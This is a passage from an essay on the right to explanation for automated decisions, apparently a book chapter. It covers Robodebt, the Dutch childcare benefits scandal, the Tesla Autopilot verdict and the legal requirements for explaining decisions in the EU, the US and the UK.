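Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people living under institutions they cannot easily leave need explanations for what she calls informed self-advocacy, or looking after their own interests. On her view, compensating them for wrong decisions without giving reasons would not meet this need. A claimant who knows how the office treats irregular earnings can plan which work to accept. If he also knows why it refused him, he can spot a mistake and contest it.

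Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that most versions of such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or harmful on balance. They have a good case against a right to the full workings of a model, which hardly any claimant could use. It is weaker against a right to know which facts and which rule decided the claim, because an office that cannot supply those can choose a different system.

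In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that those who exercise power over others must have the authority to do so and follow proper procedures, and that members of the community must be able to tell whether they meet these conditions. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the public as a whole and not only to the individuals they affect. A claimant may learn exactly how the office calculated his result and still not know who authorised the method or whether it is legal.

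An institution can also explain itself thoroughly to the wrong people. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) follows the philosopher Jeremy Waldron in distinguishing forensic accountability, which means answering for a wrong, from agent accountability, which means answering to whoever delegated the task. The World Bank, for example, is very accountable to the governments that authorise it and much less so to the people its decisions affect. Lechterman adds that we can use accountability to check conduct against a standard but not to set the standard, so engineers may answer fully to a boss whose only aim is profit.

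### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people it thought it had overpaid. The scheme used no machine learning. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. Unless the recipient provided better information, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as her earnings in every fortnight.

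Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and for the other half earned nothing and received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her annual earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the software would calculate that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights she would appear to owe A$5,850, although she had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. She might need payslips from several years earlier to prove this.

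Anyone who understood this calculation could see what was wrong with it, but the government's letters did not make the averaging clear. A Royal Commission found in 2023 that officials also did not disclose government lawyers' 2014 advice that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal to cabinet left this advice out, and the Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. Officials later misled the Ombudsman too. When Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt, the department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had little chance of hearing about his ruling.

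The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It had used averaging to claim at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It returned the money it had collected, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, so taxpayers bore the cost. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not demote or fine those who had already left.

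Vredenburgh's reason for explanation applies here, since a recipient who read "we divided your annual income by 26" could have objected at once. But she still would not have known that the method had no legal basis. The public needed the legal advice to learn that, and this is the kind of explanation Lazar has in mind. The officials did have agent accountability, since they were answering to ministers who wanted savings.

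### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay childcare benefits they were largely entitled to. A learned model played a part by scoring applications for risk from 2013, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no information about why a score was high. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Because nationality was one of the model's inputs, a regulator with access to the list of inputs could discover its use without an explanation method.

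The model influenced whom officials checked, but people had written the rules for what happened next. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. If she was entitled to €10,000 and could document only €900 of her €1,000 contribution, she might have to repay all €10,000. If officials also decided that she had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, they refused her a standard payment plan.

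*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's 2020 report on the scandal, criticised the ministers and officials who ran the system, the parliament that had passed a harsh law, and the administrative courts. The highest of those courts had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. The tax administration had also withheld information from the people who might have stopped it. In 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on this, and her memo became public only in 2020. Some parents who asked for their files received pages almost entirely blacked out.

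The government resigned in January 2021, though Mark Rutte, the prime minister, also led the next one. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration, partly because the state has immunity. The data protection regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million, but in effect one part of the state was paying another.

The unexplained scores did some harm of their own, because an official who saw only a high score could not tell that nationality had contributed to it. But a perfectly readable model would have left the repayment rule, the ignored memo and the blacked-out files as they were. In Australia the rule could be explained in a sentence, and hundreds of thousands of people still received false debts. Institutions can create this kind of opacity without a complex model, by deciding who sees letters, legal advice and rulings.

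The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and perhaps impose consequences. Cooper and colleagues adopt this definition, and forums of this kind eventually exposed both schemes. Australia already had a tribunal and an Ombudsman, but officials could disregard the tribunal and mislead the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission and the Dutch committee could question ministers and officials under oath.

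### A verdict against Tesla

Courts can divide responsibility for a learned system without knowing how it works inside. Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system relies on neural networks to recognise what is on the road. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

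The driver seemed likely to be the crumple zone that absorbs the blame, since he admitted taking his eyes off the road. But in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the US$129 million in compensation came to about US$43 million, and the jury added US$200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jurors did not need to know what each part of the network had computed. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and a jury can assess such claims from ordinary evidence. The lawyers also needed the car's record of the crash. Tesla had said it could not find the data, but an expert working for the victims later recovered them from the car's computer. The company denied hiding them on purpose. Without that record,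 the jury would have had less evidence to weigh against the driver's admission.

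## What explanation does the law require?

The jury in the Tesla case could weigh the driver's admission against the car's record of the crash. A person refused a bank loan has no such record, and what she can find out depends on what the law requires the bank or its suppliers to tell her. The law might entitle her to a description of the general method, the factors that counted in her case, a way to contest the result, or a justification of it. Few laws require all four, and some are much easier to provide than others when the model is opaque.

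### The European text and the dispute over it

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that a French law of 1978 already barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour by automated processing alone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains a much broader rule. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

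Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people about automated decision-making when it obtains their data, and Article 15 lets them ask about it later. All three use the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in Recital 71. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help judges interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

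In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that these provisions do not entitle anyone to an explanation of an individual decision. They separated explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of why it produced a particular result, and examined the possible sources of a right to the second kind. Article 22 does not include explanation among its safeguards. The European Parliament had wanted it in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the recital, presumably on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company collects data, before it has decided anything, so they can cover only the general method. Article 15 can apply afterwards, but it repeats the same words, including a reference to "envisaged consequences", and so should mean the same thing.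 Wachter and her co-authors recommended that legislators add a right to explanation of individual decisions.

Selbst and Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to exercise her right to contest the decision. They also rejected the distinction between explaining a model in general and explaining a particular decision. Most models, they argued, always give the same output for the same input, so anyone with a complete account of the model can work out why it treated one applicant as it did. This is true of the two-feature loan formula but not of the small neural network, where someone can know every number and still not know the grounds for a score. Their argument about "meaningful" is stronger, and the EU's highest court later adopted a similar one.

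### When a score counts as a decision

The court first had to settle whose decision the loan refusal was. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells scores to banks, landlords and phone companies. After it sent a lender negative information about a woman the judgment calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose the elements of the calculation or their weights. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

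In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score can itself be a decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected the applicant. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to share information about the score would fall on the bank, which did not have that information, and not on SCHUFA, which did. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

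This puts the decision a step earlier than Amoore does, before the bank has applied any threshold. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, whether a score counts as a decision depends on a factual finding about how heavily others rely on it. The university admissions scores that Lee and colleagues tested would probably not count as decisions, because they barely swayed the officers. The same credit score could be a decision when used by one bank but not when used by another. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach GDPR* (2025) describes an Austrian case in which the CJEU will have to draw this line again. The case concerns an online shop that automatically withholds payment by instalments from customers with poor ratings.

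An organisation also cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. European regulators' guidelines require meaningful involvement, not "a token review", a phrase Rijo quotes. One European data protection authority has imposed a large fine, which can still be appealed, on a platform that had stopped people from doing paid work through it. According to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, the software deactivated accounts when it detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and no human assessed the cases. By the same reasoning, a benefits office whose caseworkers confirm nearly every fraud flag may be making solely automated decisions, even if its procedures manual describes them differently.

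### What "meaningful information" contains

The second major case began when a mobile phone operator refused CK a contract worth €10 a month because the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting her credit was very good, and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". A Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the surrounding year so that she could check her own.

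In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 does give people a right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism works and of the result in their own case. Its main reason was that nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding what led to it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had read Article 15 narrowly because Article 22 does not mention a right to explanation, but the court relied on Article 22's purpose and used Recital 71 as support.

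The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" and let the person understand which of her data the company used, and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, though the judges did not rule that a company may always withhold its formula. The company must give an explanation even if its system is complex. The judges suggested that a national court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

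That suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, the method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed with this law in mind. The lender with the small neural network could easily comply by telling the applicant that one more year at her address would have lowered her score from 0.60 to 0.32. This would be exactly true even though nobody can put the network's reasoning into words. It is less clear whether it would satisfy the rest of the judgment. The phrase "actually applied" requires a faithful explanation, and a single true statement about a nearby case reveals little about procedure or principles. A lender that sent out LIME's output without checking it would have an even weaker case, since CK's complaint was that the company's account did not match what it had done.

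She could not have discovered this mismatch without the refusal, and most people have no way to test what a company tells them. The CJEU dealt with this problem indirectly, in its ruling on trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the court held that the GDPR rules this out. Review by an authority or court resembles Pasquale's qualified transparency, in which somebody inspects the system in confidence, but here a dispute over one person's file triggers the review.

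### Explanation only after a refusal

German courts have since had to decide how much detail people can demand, and when. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth held, in *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), that a credit bureau must explain which inputs affect a score, how, and with what weight. The higher court in Munich considered a broader challenge in *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025) and found no basis for a general ban on automated scoring unless the claimant could point to a specific fault in her own case.

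Four people who had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores took their cases to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's top civil court. A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted its main criteria. In October 2026 the federal judges set those rulings aside because the Dresden court had not established that a score had decided whether anybody got a contract. SCHUFA presented this as a victory, but *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the written reasons still require it to explain a score that was decisive. It must then say how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another, and it cannot refuse by appealing to business secrecy in general terms. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* adds that SCHUFA's 2023 letters, which listed scores and ratings in a table, would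 not have been enough.

The judges also eased a problem that the SCHUFA case had created. A rejected customer can hardly prove that the bank relied on her score, because she cannot see how it made its decision. She now has to show only that SCHUFA sent a score and that a refusal soon followed, and the court will presume that one led to the other. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* compares this to inferring lightning from thunder and calls it the progressive part of the judgment, but objects that nobody can demand the details until she has lost the loan or the flat. This is a real weakness if, as Vredenburgh argues, people need explanations to plan their lives as well as to contest past decisions.

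A new German law largely removes the restriction. From 20 November 2026, it requires SCHUFA to explain its calculation whether or not the person has suffered a disadvantage, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). t3n's *BGH-Urteil zum Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that SCHUFA had already introduced a new score in March 2026, which runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 defined criteria. A bureau that has to explain millions of scores has a good commercial reason to choose a method people can follow.

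EU credit law also changed on 20 November. Under Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive, when a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. She can also give her own view and ask for a review. The right applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an official make the final decision.

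### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains an explicit right to explanation. Under Article 86, a person can obtain from the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: the role the system played in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also rest on the output of a high-risk system from the list in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, hiring and border control. (The Article leaves out one category, critical infrastructure.)

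Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it applies even when a human makes the final decision. It is narrower in that it covers only the listed uses, and only where no other EU law already provides the right. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it. And because the deployer must give the explanation, a bank may have to explain a decision when the credit bureau has given it only a score. The CJEU was worried about this gap in the SCHUFA case.

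The Act set a general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved the duties for Annex III systems, the only ones Article 86 covers, to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's draft of the amendment postponed the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a separate chapter. Under that draft, the right to an explanation formally began in August 2026, but a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Anyone who wants an explanation before then would do better to rely on the GDPR.

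Two national courts asked the CJEU about Article 86 before it applied. In the first case, a Bulgarian phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), he argued that Article 86 covered the company's automatic calculation of fees. The first question in the official notice of *YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) is whether a consumer may learn which elements and parameters produced his invoices. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thinks neither reference can succeed under Article 86 yet. Billing is also not on the Annex III list.

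According to EU Law Radar, the national court in the other case, C-245/25, asks whether it is enough that an expert has verified the system's result using his own skill and experience. An expert's check may be a good reason to believe the result, as Durán and Jongsma would say, but it should not be enough, because the person affected would still not know the main elements of the decision and could contest only the expert's reputation.

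### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, though California has adopted rules on automated decisions that apply from January 2027. Americans have, however, had a right to reasons for credit decisions since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender may not simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

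The official commentary on Regulation B shows how modest this right is. The lender must name the factors it actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can cite "length of residence" without saying whether she had stayed too long or not long enough. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

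It lets lenders choose between methods of picking the reasons, too. One is to find the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people who only just passed. Another compares her with all applicants. Take the applicant with three late payments and two years at her address, whom the two-feature formula refuses at a threshold of 0.5. These comparison groups are made up:

| Comparison group | Average late payments | Average years at address | Her shortfall on late payments | Her shortfall on residence | Main reason |
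| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who only just passed | 3 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.4 | Length of residence |
| All applicants | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | Late payments |

Both letters would be lawful and accurate, but they would answer slightly different questions. Their explanations depend on the choice of baseline, as SHAP's do, even though the formula here is fully transparent.

The difficulty is greater for opaque models, because the lender first has to find out which factors mattered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator in this field, told lenders in a 2022 circular that they may not use a model so complex that they cannot give specific reasons. It noted that post hoc methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In a 2023 circular, it warned them not to tick the nearest item on its sample form if that was not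 the real reason. The bureau can easily reverse such guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the circulars, because it comes from the Act and the regulation, neither of which contains an exception for complicated models.

### A sentence and a dismissal

Outside credit decisions, Americans usually have to rely on the constitutional right to due process, which requires the state to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Two courts applied this right to secret scores within a year of each other and reached different results.

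Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge, who had a COMPAS report that rated Loomis a high risk, sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the report because its maker would not reveal how COMPAS weighted its factors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers about himself that had gone into the score, and that the score had not been decisive. The court ordered that future reports carry written warnings, including one that the weighting is secret, and barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

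A right to check the inputs has some value, but it did not enable Glenn Rodríguez to show how much the wrong answer he found in his COMPAS assessment mattered. The warnings do not help much either, since a judge told that the weighting is secret still does not know how far to discount the score. The finding that the score was not decisive rested largely on the trial judge's statement that he would have passed the same sentence without it. He may well have been right, but the shoppers were just as sure, wrongly, that the position of the stockings had not influenced them.

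The teachers in Houston did better. Their school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and dismissed some teachers largely because their EVAAS scores were low. A private company, SAS, ran the calculations and kept the details secret. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, and the district did not check them. Correcting one teacher's score would have meant rerunning the whole analysis, which might have changed everyone else's.

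In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets. If the teachers won, the remedy would be for the district to stop dismissing people on the basis of secret scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

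The judge rejected the teachers' other main argument, that EVAAS was too poor a measure of teaching for the district to use. The constitution required only a rational connection between the scores and the aim of better teaching, and he thought even a crude measure could meet that test. The district therefore had to let a teacher check that it had calculated her score correctly, but it did not have to give her a good reason for judging her by that score.

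### Britain's change of default

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. According to Rijo, organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means if they provide safeguards, whereas EU law forbids such decisions unless an exception applies. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

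The safeguards are similar to the European ones. An organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. British law still contains the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments came after Britain had left the EU, so British courts may consider them but need not follow them. A British applicant can therefore rely on much the same wording as an Austrian one, but it is less certain what explanation that wording entitles her to.

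### What an opaque model can supply

The table sets out what each of these rules demands.

| Rule | General method | Factors in this case | A way to contest | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role | Main elements | Not in itself | No |
| US credit law | No | Principal reasons | Errors in credit reports, under a separate law | No |
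| *Loomis* | No | Inputs only | Inputs only | No |
| Houston ruling | Enough to verify a score | Enough to verify a score | Yes | No |
| UK law since 2026 | Yes | Information about the decision | Yes | No |

An organisation that uses an opaque model can describe its general method by stating what data it used, what the model was trained to predict, how often the model is wrong and what happens to people who score above the threshold. It cannot state the rule the model learned, so a court that read "principles actually applied" literally might find the description inadequate.

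American law's requirement for explaining the factors in an individual case is almost the hardest to meet. Ranking the principal reasons behind a neural network's score requires attribution methods that can give conflicting results, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the usual ways of interpreting those results are unreliable. The CJEU's suggestion is much easier to follow, because the lender can change one entry, rerun the model and report the result. Legislators who want truthful explanations of opaque models' decisions should require tested changes of this kind. If they think applicants deserve the principal reasons, they should accept that some models will be unlawful for lending, as the 2022 circular implied.

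The right to contest a decision depends more on the organisation than on the model. The organisation has to employ someone who can see the file and has the time and authority to reverse the result. Opacity still makes a decision harder to contest, because a claimant who does not know which facts affected it has to guess what to dispute.

No model, readable or opaque, can supply a justification. European law goes furthest towards requiring one. A company needs a legal basis for an automated decision, and a national law that authorises such decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures against discrimination. The German rule in force when OQ applied for her loan also required lenders to use only data shown to be relevant by a scientifically recognised method, and forbade scores based on addresses alone. A bureau could meet the relevance requirement even with the most opaque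 network, by testing it. But the ban on scoring by address alone applied however well addresses predicted default, because legislators had decided that where people live is not, by itself, a good enough reason to refuse them credit.
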